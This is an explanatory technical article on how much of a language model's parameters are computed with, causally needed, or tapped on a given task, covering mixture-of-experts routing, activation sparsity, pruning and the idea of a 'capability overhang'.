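# Parameter count and actual use: how much of a neural network works on a given task, and what that says about hidden ability

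## What parameters are, and four meanings of "using" them

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets these numbers, which then stay the same for every question the network handles. For language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the parameter count is the usual measure of size. According to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*, a model with "7 billion parameters" contains 7 billion such numbers, which together encode whatever it has learned about language, knowledge and reasoning.

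The parameter count does not measure how many parameters matter for any one answer. People commonly make two opposing claims about this.

One claim is that a model uses only a small percentage of its "brain" on a given task. ACM RVCE's *The 15% Rule*, an article by engineering students, puts the share at 15% for jobs like debugging a Python script or summarizing a lecture. It calls the other 85% "dead weight" that uses memory and electricity and adds nothing to the output.

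The other claim is that a model with a trillion parameters must be able to do far more than its answers show. A more careful version of this claim doesn't depend on size. In March 2023 the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reposted a remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a "capability overhang", meaning that when it was released, neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what it could do. A later LessWrong post, *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, extends the idea to newer models. Its author, who had studied open-source models at the company Conjecture, points out that most of what people now know GPT-3 can do was unknown when it came out. Because companies have since put more effort into building the next model than into studying the last one, he expects the newest models to have "a lot of untapped capabilities".

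Both claims depend on the word "use", which can mean at least four things here. Telling these meanings apart requires some vocabulary, which is easiest to learn from a model with few enough parameters to count by hand.

### Counting the parameters of a small model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained such a model so they could take it apart. It is a transformer, the standard design for language models, at a tiny fraction of the usual size.

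A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. A table called the embedding holds a row of 768 numbers for each token, and the model starts by copying the row for the token it has just read. The copied numbers then change with the context. They are activations, which the network computes anew for each input, whereas the parameters stay the same for every input.

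The activations then go through four layers with the same structure but separate parameters. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the activations for "bank" are different after "river" than after "savings". The MLP works on one token at a time. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and shrinks the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 intermediate units is a neuron.

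Almost all of this work is multiplication by weight matrices. A weight matrix is a grid of parameters (here "weight" and "parameter" mean the same thing), and applying it means multiplying the incoming activations by the weights and adding up the products. A matrix that turns 768 numbers into 3,072 needs 768 × 3,072 weights. The MLP has two matrices of this size, one that expands the activations and one that shrinks them back. Attention has four matrices of 768 × 768. Two of them compute the queries and keys, whose match sets how much each earlier token counts. The third computes the values, which carry the information across, and the fourth feeds the result back into the main stream of activations.

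After the last layer, the model compares the final 768 numbers with every row of the embedding table to score each of the 50,277 tokens that could come next. Many models keep a separate table for this step. Here the embeddings are "tied", meaning that the model uses the same table for lookup and scoring, so the table's parameters are counted only once. The whole process, from lookup to scores, is one forward pass and predicts one token. To write a paragraph, the model runs a forward pass for each token.

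| Part | Calculation | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, four layers | 4 × 4 × 768² | 9,437,184 | 14% |
| MLPs, four layers | 4 × 2 × 768 × 3,072 | 18,874,368 | 28% |
| Embedding table | 50,277 × 768 | 38,612,736 | 58% |
| Total | | 66,924,288 | 100% |

So there are about 28.3 million parameters in the layers and 38.6 million in the embeddings, 67 million in all, which agrees with the rounded totals that Bushnaq and colleagues give. (Small steps that rescale the activations add a few thousand at most.)

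More than half of this model's parameters are in its embedding table, which is in effect a dictionary. The share is this large in small models because the embedding table grows in proportion to the width, while the matrices in the layers grow with its square, and large models also have many more layers. For a typical mid-sized model, the University of New Mexico gives a rough split of 38% attention, 50% feed-forward layers and 5–10% embeddings, though the exact proportions depend on the design. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, works through a model with 64 layers, a width of 4,096 and about 16 billion parameters. Embeddings make up less than 2% of the total. Attention accounts for only a quarter of the parameters in the layers, because each MLP uses three matrices instead of two.

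### What one token costs

In a forward pass, each weight in a matrix takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. *How To Scale Your Model* derives this rule from the shapes of the matrices, and EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives the same figure. The small model therefore performs roughly 134 million operations per token. A model a thousand times larger, if built the same way, would perform about a thousand times as many.

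The rule leaves out the arithmetic attention does when it matches a token against earlier ones, which multiplies activations by other activations without using any parameters. This work grows with the length of the text. In the small model, it adds only about a ninth to the arithmetic of the layers at the full context of 512 tokens. In the larger designs that How To Scale Your Model considers, it exceeds the rest of the arithmetic during training only when the text is longer than eight times the model's width, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of about 8,000.

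The rule does not take difficulty into account. A dense model, one that computes with essentially all its parameters for every token, does as much arithmetic to produce "York" after "New" as to produce the last digit of a long multiplication, apart from that effect of text length. Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers*, treats this as waste, because a common token in a predictable place gets the same computation at every layer as a rare one in an unfamiliar construction but needs far less. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, make the same observation about most large language models. The amount of arithmetic behind a token is therefore a poor guide to how hard the problem was.

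An ordinary model can do more computation on a hard question by writing more. In a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and each token of that reasoning takes another forward pass. Two hundred tokens of reasoning would take the small model about 27 billion additional operations, with the same 67 million parameters throughout.

### Four meanings

Suppose a model has learned both chess and French. Someone describes a chess position in English and asks for White's best move. How much of the model does the answer use?

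If "using" a parameter means *computing with* it, a dense model uses nearly all of its parameters on any task. It multiplies and adds the weights that matter for French verb endings even when the task involves no French, because nothing in its design checks whether they are relevant. The exception is mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. The number of parameters computed with is the easiest of the four quantities to find, since it can be worked out from the model's architecture without running the model.

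But a weight can be included in the arithmetic and make no difference to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues describe two ways this happens. The incoming activations may be orthogonal to the directions that a set of weights responds to, so the products add up to zero. Or a neuron may stay off because its nonlinear function is ReLU, a common choice that turns any negative input into zero. Say a neuron has two incoming weights, 2 and −3, and both incoming activations are 1. The sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Every weight leading out of that neuron is then multiplied by zero, so the output is the same as it would be without those weights.

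A part of the network is *causally needed* for an input if ablating it (removing it or setting it to zero) changes the output for that input by more than a stated tolerance. The tolerance matters because effects are often tiny but not zero. For instance, the 67-million-parameter model uses a smoother activation function than ReLU, so its neurons seldom output exactly zero.

There is evidence that much of what a model needs for French can be separated in this way. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) identified about 23,000 neurons, some 1% of the total, as specific to particular languages in the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. Switching off the French ones sharply raised the model's perplexity on French text, meaning it predicted that text much worse. Most other languages were affected much less, though switching off one language's neurons could also hurt prediction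 in related languages. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in three more recent models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, where zeroing the neurons tied to a language or culture mainly hurt prediction of text from that language or culture.

None of these experiments involved chess, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that removing the French neurons wouldn't change White's move. The experiments also measured averages over many texts, which can hide the occasional sentence where a supposedly French neuron matters. "Causally needed" always refers to a particular input or set of inputs.

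Another meaning of "using" parameters is *retrieving information stored* in them. The model may have learned that the French name for the bishop is *fou*, "fool", but its answer to the English chess question doesn't draw on that fact. The answer might draw on the rules of the game and some opening theory. Stored information is naturally measured in bits, as on a hard disk. There is no reason to expect one fact per parameter, because a fact may be spread over many weights and a single weight may help store many facts. Retrieving information from weights is also different from causally needing them. The weights that let the model parse the question's wording are needed for a sensible answer, even though they supply no chess knowledge.

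The remaining meaning concerns ability *shown in performance*, or how good the model's move is compared with the best it could have produced. The model might blunder when it has to reply at once but find a forced win when it first writes out a chain of thought. Its parameters are the same in both cases, and so is the number it computes with on each forward pass. The results differ because of elicitation, the researchers' term for how someone draws an answer out of a model. Elicitation includes prompting, giving the model tools, letting it try several times, and sometimes further training, which does change the parameters. Measuring use in this sense requires comparing scores, and inspecting the weights can't replace that.

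A few changes to the example show that the four meanings are only loosely connected. If we ask the same chess question in French, the French neurons probably become necessary, while the arithmetic per token stays the same and the chess knowledge needed for the answer hardly changes. If we ablate the French neurons and return to English, the model can no longer use much of what it stored, but its chess may be no worse. If we instead leave the model intact and let it think for more tokens, its move may improve a great deal, even though it has no new parameters or stored information.

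The 15% article shows how easily these meanings can be confused. ACM RVCE write that 85% of a model is dead weight on any given task, but also that a standard transformer passes through almost every weight each time it generates a token. These statements contradict each other under a single meaning of "use", but they are compatible if the first is about parameters causally needed, as "without adding anything to the output" suggests, and the second is about parameters computed with. The trillion-parameter claim requires a larger inference, from the number of parameters a model contains to the quality of answers it could give. The LessWrong post argues only about performance, and its argument would apply just as well to a small model that nobody had studied closely.

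## Parameters computed with: total and active counts in mixture-of-experts models

If the 15% in the engineering students' article meant parameters computed with, it would be too high for the largest open models of 2026. These are mixture-of-experts models, which compute with roughly 3% to 5% of their parameters for each token. The rest are idle for that token but may be used soon after, because the model selects experts again at every token.

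### How a model chooses its experts

A mixture-of-experts model is a transformer in which most or all layers contain many MLPs side by side, called experts, instead of a single MLP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters) from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 384 experts in each of its 61 layers. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each layer also has one shared expert, which runs for every token.

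When a token's activations reach such a layer, the model multiplies them by a small weight matrix called the router, which gives one score per expert. The model keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the others. It converts the k scores into weights that add up to 1, runs the chosen experts, and sums their outputs in proportion to those weights. If the layer has a shared expert, its output goes into the sum too. With a term for the shared expert added, the formula that Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give in *Elastic MoE* is:

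y = S(x) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), where gᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σ exp(hⱼ)

Here x stands for the token's activations, S for the shared expert, Eᵢ for expert i, and hᵢ for its score. Both sums run over only the k chosen experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 0.5, 1 and −1, and k is 2. The model uses the first and third experts. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The model never multiplies anything by the parameters of the other two. A skipped expert therefore differs from an inactive neuron in a dense model, because a dense model has to compute a neuron's output to determine that the neuron is inactive.

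Each layer has its own router, and training sets the router's weights along with all the others. Nobody assigns a subject to an expert, despite the name. In DeepSeek-V4's first three layers, a fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts instead of a learned router, so "bank" goes to the same experts after "river" as after "savings".

Designers disagree about whether shared experts help. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, shared experts provide a baseline of common knowledge and keep the routing stable, so the other experts can specialize. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) left them out of the models in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* because earlier work had found mixed or negative effects and their own preliminary tests showed no meaningful difference.

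### Counting the active parameters

The number of active parameters is the number that always run plus the number in the chosen experts:

active = always-on + (layers with experts × k × parameters per expert)

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives exact figures for a model with 31.75 billion parameters. The model has 23 layers with experts, each containing 128 experts of 9,977,856 parameters. The router picks six experts per token in each layer, so the chosen experts account for 23 × 6 × 9,977,856, or about 1.38 billion parameters. Shared experts, attention and the other parts that always run bring the active count to 3.31 billion.

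So the router picks 4.7% of the experts, but the model computes with 10.4% of its parameters. *What Broke & Why* warns against confusing the two. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, whose name gives its total and active parameter counts in billions, runs 2.1% of its experts for each token (including the shared one) but uses 4.3% of its parameters. The always-on parts, which are the same for every token, can make up much of the active count even in a very large model. Based on the dimensions in DeepSeek's report, the six experts chosen in each layer of V4-Pro add up to about 24 billion parameters across the model, roughly half of its 49 billion active ones.

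Conventions for counting active parameters also differ. The 3.31 billion above excludes the input embedding table, and including it gives 3.75 billion. Excluding it is reasonable when counting only parameters used in arithmetic, since the model just looks up one row of the table for each token. *KITE* (2026) also excludes the output table, which the model does multiply by. Small differences between published active counts therefore mean little.

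The table below gives counts for five open-weight models from 2026. The counts for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 come from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), those for the South Korean model A.X K2 from *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), and those for GLM-5.3-Flash from *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts chosen per layer | Source |
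|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (3.7%) | 16 of 896 (1.8%) | *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion (3.1%) | 6 of 384 (1.6%) | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion (4.8%) | 8 of 256 (3.1%) | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion (5.6%) | 8 of 288 (2.8%) | *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* |
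| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion (4.6%) | 6 of 256 (2.3%) | *DeepSeek-V4* |

Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral introduced in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active (Franzen, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, 2026). NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Super uses a larger share, computing with 12 billion of its 120 billion parameters. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model when it came out in July. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is now the largest, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

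OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't calculate these percentages for them. Nakamura and colleagues list Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the flagship models that use mixture-of-experts. The Chinese company Baidu has been more open about ERNIE 5, though it keeps the model's weights private. *MoE Model Sparsity*, by eliebak, lists ERNIE 5 at 2.4 trillion parameters, with less than 3% active.

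Developers can raise the total count without raising the active count much. The makers of A.X K2 increased the number of experts per layer from 192 in its predecessor to 256, and the active count stayed at 33 billion. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the total rose from 355 billion in GLM-4.7 to 744 billion in GLM-5, while the active count rose only from 32 billion to 40 billion. *What Broke & Why* describes a general trend toward activating a smaller share of parameters, though not every family follows it. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters out of a trillion, or 3.2%, and the share rose slightly to 3.7% in its successor, K3.

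The active count leaves out some of attention's arithmetic, because that part uses no parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more active parameters than the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 (49 billion against 37 billion), but with a million tokens of context it does only 27% as much arithmetic per token, because DeepSeek redesigned the attention.

### From one token to a whole text

All these percentages describe a single token, and the share of experts used grows quickly over a text. Suppose a layer picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, as A.X K2's layers do, and picks them uniformly at random. Each expert has a 1 in 32 chance of running for a given token, so the chance that it has not run after n tokens is (31/32)ⁿ. The expected share of the layer's experts used is 3.1% after one token, 50% after 22 and 96% after 100. A chain of thought of 200 tokens would leave about one expert in 600 unused.

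DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses a smaller share of its experts for each token, 6 of 384, so the total share used would grow more slowly, reaching 79% after 100 tokens. Including the always-on parameters, one paragraph of text would use about 1.25 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, though no single token uses more than 49 billion.

Real routing is uneven, which lowers these figures. If half of the 256 experts took 90% of the traffic, 100 tokens would use about 73% of the experts instead of 96%. *STEM* (Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which routing was so uneven that a large fraction of the experts remained undertrained. Gu and colleagues trained a model to use two of 32 experts at a time and found that most of the possible pairs seldom or never ran for the same token.

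Developers counter this by adding a load-balancing term to the training objective, which penalizes overuse of some experts. But this term usually evens out use across the whole training set, not within each document. An expert for French and an expert for chess could be used equally often across a mixed collection of texts, and the French expert could still go unused throughout an English conversation about chess. DeepSeek-V4's training adds a weak penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text, which makes it less likely that an expert will go unused for a whole text.

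How soon a model has used all its experts therefore depends on how far they specialize by topic, language or type of token. Neither load balancing nor the routing mechanism determines this. *What Gets Activated* (2026), a study that looks for experts tied to particular domains, describes the router as handling each token independently. The router could send all French tokens to the same few experts, or sort tokens by grammar regardless of language.

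Some designs assign parameters to particular tokens, as DeepSeek-V4 does in its first three layers. STEM, a design by Sadhukhan and colleagues, goes further. In MLPs with three weight matrices, it replaces one matrix with a table that has a separate row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token uses only its own row. With the vocabulary and number of neurons of the 67-million-parameter model described earlier, one such table would hold 50,277 × 3,072, or about 154 million, parameters. This is more than twice as many as the whole model has, but a single token would use only 3,072 of the table's parameters.

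In such a model, only tokens that haven't already appeared in a text use new rows, so the number of parameters used grows with the number of distinct tokens. Sadhukhan and colleagues tested the design at sizes of 350 million and 1 billion parameters. Compared with dense models, it improved overall accuracy by up to 3–4% and used about a third fewer MLP parameters per token. On a test of finding one fact in a long text, its lead over the dense model grew from 8.4% to 13% as the text got longer. They attribute this growth to the larger number of distinct parameters that a longer text uses, which fits the result, but the comparison doesn't isolate this as the cause.

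Large models have begun to include lookup tables too. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has one with 51 billion parameters, indexed by short runs of tokens. A similar table holds about 31 billion of the 68.5 billion parameters in LongCat Flash Lite. According to eliebak, LongCat's router can also pick experts that pass the activations through unchanged. The amount of computation then varies from token to token, so a single active count can only be an average.

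### What total and active parameters each buy

Developers can vary the total and active counts separately to test what each contributes. In an early study, *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), Jelassi and colleagues found that adding experts improved memorization more than reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues followed up by training a large set of models that varied in width, the number of experts per layer (from 8 to 256) and the number of experts used per token (from 2 to 16). All the models had 16 layers and learned from the same 125 billion tokens of text.

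They tested memory with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene. They tested reasoning with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and a harder variant of it. When they added experts but kept the number of active experts fixed, the models got steadily better at predicting their training text and at the two memory tests. Math improved only up to a point and then got worse, so some models with more parameters and better text prediction solved fewer problems.

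Models with more active parameters had better peak scores on math, and among models that predicted text equally well, those that did more computation per token reasoned better. When there were few active parameters, adding idle experts still helped, even for math, but when there were many, models that used a larger share of their experts did better. A separate set of models trained on Python code showed the same reversal on two programming tests.

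Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether two methods could remove the decline in the finished models. They had each model answer every GSM8K problem 128 times and took the most common answer. Separately, they trained the models further on math problems with reinforcement learning. Both methods raised scores, but the models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer. If these models had reasoning ability in their extra experts, neither method revealed it.

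Their explanation is that adding experts gives the model more room to store facts but leaves each expert with less training data. In a layer that picks 2 of 8 experts, each expert learns from a quarter of the tokens on average, or about 31 billion in this experiment. In a layer that picks 2 of 256, each learns from about 1 billion. Math scores were best at around 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all the model's parameters. For 125 billion tokens, that is about 6 billion parameters.

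The fixed amount of data also limits how far the result generalizes, because adding experts always meant less data per parameter. Nakamura and colleagues accept that more data could shift the best design toward more idle experts, even for reasoning. Developers now train on far more text. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. That is about 21 tokens per parameter, so despite its size the model is outside the range where the small models declined.

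DeepSeek's own comparison of V4-Pro with V4-Flash shows a similar difference between recall and reasoning at a much larger scale. Before any chat training, Pro scored 55.2 on a test of short factual questions and Flash scored 30.1. Their scores were much closer on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks (87.5 and 86.9), and on GSM8K, a math test (92.6 and 90.8). The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because Pro has 3.8 times as many active parameters as Flash as well as 5.6 times as many total parameters. Scores near 90 also leave little room for a gap, and on a harder math test Pro led by 64.5 to 57.4.

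Neither count is a reliable guide to performance across model generations. V4-Flash beat the older V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests, including that factual test, with less than half the total parameters and about a third of the active ones. DeepSeek credits improvements in design, data and training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, that ranks first or second among open models on most coding and agent tests. All but one of the models it was compared with have more active parameters.

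### Switching on more of the experts

If idle experts held extra ability for the task at hand, switching more of them on should improve a model's performance. This is easy to test, because changing k leaves every parameter the same. Gu and colleagues tested it on four models after giving each the same brief additional training with its usual number of experts. The table shows average scores over nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The expert counts exclude shared experts, which always run.

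| Model | Routed experts per token in training | Half as many | Same number | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B with 32 small added experts per layer | 2 | 45.48 | 47.88 | 48.05 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 | 35.31 | 41.35 | 41.09 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 | 47.18 | 51.07 | 50.94 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 6 | 69.64 | 71.60 | 70.96 |

Halving the number of experts lowered scores by 2 to 6 points. Doubling it changed the average by less than a point, and lowered it for three of the four models. Gu and colleagues write in their abstract that performance "degrades rapidly" when more experts run. That is a stronger claim than these averages support, since most of the changes are about as small as the variation between repeated runs. Still, the extra experts clearly didn't help much. The best evidence for a reserve of hidden ability is GSM8K, where doubling the experts raised the score of all four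 models, but only by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

The test covers only the idle experts that the router ranked just below the cutoff. If the router ranks experts well, these are the idle experts most likely to help, and adding experts from further down the list seems to do harm. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports a finer-grained version of the test on models with 256 experts. One model that had learned to use up to four experts at a time had a perplexity of 12.61 with four (lower is better), 12.36 with five, 12.63 with eight and 13.41 with twelve.

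Gu and colleagues argue that running more of a model's experts can make it worse because the experts haven't been trained to work together. The model adds the experts' outputs, so each expert's contribution has to fit with those of the others running at the same time. Training with two experts at a time covers only certain pairs, and running six produces many combinations that rarely or never occurred in training. In the researchers' measurements, performance fell as the combinations became less like those used in training.

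That is only a correlation, but they also tested the idea by changing the training. Instead of always running the top two experts, for example, their method draws two at random from a larger group of high-scoring ones, so that more pairs are trained together without extra computation. It also trains the router to rank experts more decisively. After this training, running twice as many experts raised the average score of all four models by 0.8 to 1.4 points. With six experts, the LLaMA2-based model scored 49.50, compared with 48.15 without the random draws and 49.08 without the change to the router, so most of the benefit came from training new combinations of experts.

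A model can also run different experts. *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (2026) partly randomizes which experts run, which makes a model's reasoning more varied without extra computation. This variety can help when a model gets several attempts at a problem, since one may succeed where the usual choice of experts fails. Any such gain would appear as a difference between the results of one attempt and many, while the number of active parameters per token would stay the same.

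## Parts that can be skipped: inactive neurons, pruning and the density of computation

Mixture-of-experts routing selects which weights to leave out before computing with them. A dense model uses all its weights, but much of its arithmetic makes little difference to the answer. Published estimates of how much measure three different things, which are often conflated. The first is how many neurons output exactly zero for the current token. The second is how many output values so small that replacing them with zero barely changes the prediction. The third is how many weights can be deleted permanently, for all inputs, with little loss in performance on average.

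Skipping an activation that is exactly zero doesn't change the network's output, but skipping a small activation or deleting a weight usually does. Results for those two methods therefore depend on how much change the researchers accepted and which texts they used to measure it.

### What a zero makes irrelevant

As an example, suppose a layer has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output. Neuron A has incoming weights of 2 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. Neuron B has incoming weights of 1 and −2 and an outgoing weight of 10.

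| Token | Inputs | Neuron A | Neuron B | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 3 | 5 | −5, which ReLU turns into 0 | 2.5 |
| Second | 3 and 1 | 7 | 1 | 13.5 |

B's outgoing weight has no effect for the first token but supplies 10 of the 13.5 for the second.

B's incoming weights matter for the first token because they keep B off. Deleting the −2 would raise B's output from 0 to 1 and the layer's output from 2.5 to 12.5. So a zero activation makes only the neuron's outgoing weights irrelevant, and only for that token.

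Most current models use MLPs with three weight matrices, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers, a gate and a value, and passes on the product. If the gate is zero, the value doesn't matter for that token, and neither do the weights that compute it. The model still has to compute the gate, which takes about a third of the MLP's arithmetic.

### Activations small enough to skip

Activation sparsity is the share of activations that are zero, or small enough to skip, for a given token. *Deja Vu* (2023), an early system for exploiting this sparsity in large language models, used small predictors to estimate which parts of a model were needed for each token. Skipping the rest cut response time by more than half without a drop in quality. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work was based on an estimate that a model could skip more than 80% of its attention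 heads (the parallel units that divide the work of an attention block) and 95% of its MLP neurons.

ReLU produces exact zeros, but most current models use smoother functions such as SiLU and GELU, whose outputs are seldom exactly zero, so researchers have to decide which activations are small enough to treat as zero. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept the largest activations in a layer for each token until their absolute values made up a chosen fraction of the layer's total, and set the rest to zero. With activations of 6, −3, 0.7 and 0.3 and a fraction of 0.9, this rule keeps the 6 and the −3 and sets the other half of the activations to zero.

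They then lowered the fraction until the model's average accuracy on nine tests fell to 99% of its original value. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neuron outputs they could zero at that point rose with size:

| Gemma 3 model | Neuron outputs zeroed at 99% of original accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 50% |
| 4 billion | 59% |
| 12 billion | 69% |
| 27 billion | 74% |

This tendency has exceptions. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion-parameter model tolerated having 71% of its activations set to zero, while the 32-billion model tolerated only 66%. Training also matters, since the 27-billion Gemma reached 84% after instruction tuning. The result depends on which activations are zeroed as well. When these were the MLPs' inputs rather than the neurons' outputs, the Gemma models tolerated only 29% to 51%. Tolerance also varied between tests, with no simple relation to their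 difficulty.

Szatkowski and colleagues left attention unchanged, and they could identify the small neuron outputs only after computing all of them. The 74% therefore doesn't show that the 27-billion model needs only 26% of its parameters for a token. To save the work, a system has to predict which outputs will be small before computing them, as *Deja Vu* did. Szatkowski and colleagues estimate the practical speedup from activation sparsity at roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times.

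The percentage of activations that can be skipped rises quickly as one accepts a larger loss, up to a point. In *ActTail*, Hou, Song and colleagues (2026) zeroed the smallest inputs to the weight matrices in both the attention layers and the MLPs of LLaMA-2-7B. Perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles rose from 5.11 with no zeroing to 5.86 with 60% of the inputs zeroed, 8.09 with 70% and 28.43 with 80%. Someone who accepts a 15% rise in perplexity can therefore report that 60% of these activations are unnecessary, but there is no similar case for 80%. The method also matters, since zeroing the same share in every matrix, instead of zeroing fewer inputs in the more sensitive ones, gave a perplexity of 36.37 at 80%.

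### Similar ability with very different numbers of active neurons

In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text. Each layer had 5,632 neurons. One version used SiLU for its gates, one used ReLU, and one used ReLU with a small penalty on activations during training.

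| Version | Active neurons per layer, on average | Mean accuracy on seven tests | Prediction loss on text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 5,632 (100%) | 47.1% | 2.240 |
| ReLU | 911 (16%) | 46.4% | 2.255 |
| ReLU with penalty | 29 (0.5%) | 46.2% | 2.297 |

"Active" here means not exactly zero, so the 100% for SiLU includes many neurons that the model could skip under a looser standard. Even so, the version with the penalty does nearly as well with 29 active neurons per layer as the plain ReLU version with 911. The number of active neurons reflects the activation function and the training more than it reflects ability.

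The accuracy scores may understate how much the penalty harms performance. All the tests are multiple choice, and on one, a commonsense test with five options per question, the models score about 21%, so close to chance that the penalty could hardly lower the score. The prediction loss, which was about 2% higher with the penalty, is a more sensitive measure. With stronger penalties, accuracy also began to fall once fewer than 0.5% of the neurons were active.

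The number of active neurons varies widely between tokens. In many layers, the maximum for a single token was more than ten times the average. Tokens that activated few neurons included fragments of web addresses ("doi", "nih") and the beginnings of contractions ("doesn", "couldn"), after which the next token is easy to guess. Words that strongly indicate a passage's topic, such as "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde", activated many. So did the first few tokens of a text, where the model has little context. The count of operations per token doesn't reflect these differences.

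With the penalty, more than 30% of the neurons stayed at zero for at least a million tokens in a row. Such "dead" neurons look safe to delete permanently. Cetin and colleagues revived almost all of them by partly resetting their weights during training. The revived neurons were active for some tokens, but the new model had about the same accuracy (46.6%) and still used 29 neurons per layer for an average token.

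### Deleting weights for good

Pruning sets weights to zero permanently. *SparseGPT* (2023) showed that very large models can be pruned without retraining. It removed 60% of the weights (more than 100 billion) from each of OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, then the largest open models, with a negligible increase in perplexity.

SparseGPT and similar methods work through a model one matrix at a time. They run a sample of text, the calibration data, through the model and look for weights whose removal changes the matrix's output the least. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, write the goal as choosing a pruned matrix Ŵ, with a fixed number of nonzero weights, that minimizes

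‖(W − Ŵ)X‖²

where W is the original matrix and X holds the activations that the calibration text produces. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones. Wanda, a simpler method, scores each weight by its size and the typical size of the activations it multiplies, and removes those with the lowest scores.

The two-neuron layer shows how this can go wrong. Suppose every token in the calibration text resembles the first one, so B is always off. Deleting B's outgoing weight of 10 then causes no error on that text, so the method will delete it. For a token like the second one, the output will then be 3.5 instead of 13.5. If only one token in a thousand is like that, the average loss on ordinary text will hardly change.

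A weight can also be removable even if the model uses it constantly. Suppose B had an exact copy, and each had an outgoing weight of 5. Deleting one of these weights and doubling the other would leave every output unchanged, although both had contributed before. Successful pruning therefore shows that a model can work without certain weights once others compensate for them, but not that those weights were unused.

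### What an unchanged average can hide

Later studies looked for damage that SparseGPT's measures, perplexity and average accuracy, miss. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) found that the smallest weights, which look the most expendable, hold knowledge that harder tasks need. Further training did not restore the lost performance, even when the deleted weights could grow back. According to *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025), the average score of larger models such as LLaMA-13B stays flat up to 50–60% pruning, but question answering collapses in almost every model beyond 40–50%. Newer, more compact models such as LLaMA-3.2-3B also lose performance at lower pruning levels than the older OPT-13B, so SparseGPT's 60% figure may not apply to current models.

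Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used the pruning method Wanda, calibrated on English text, to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B. They then tested the model on questions about short passages in nine languages. When the model had to write its own answers, accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. On a test with 95 English questions for every 5 in Swahili, accuracy would fall by only about 2 points.

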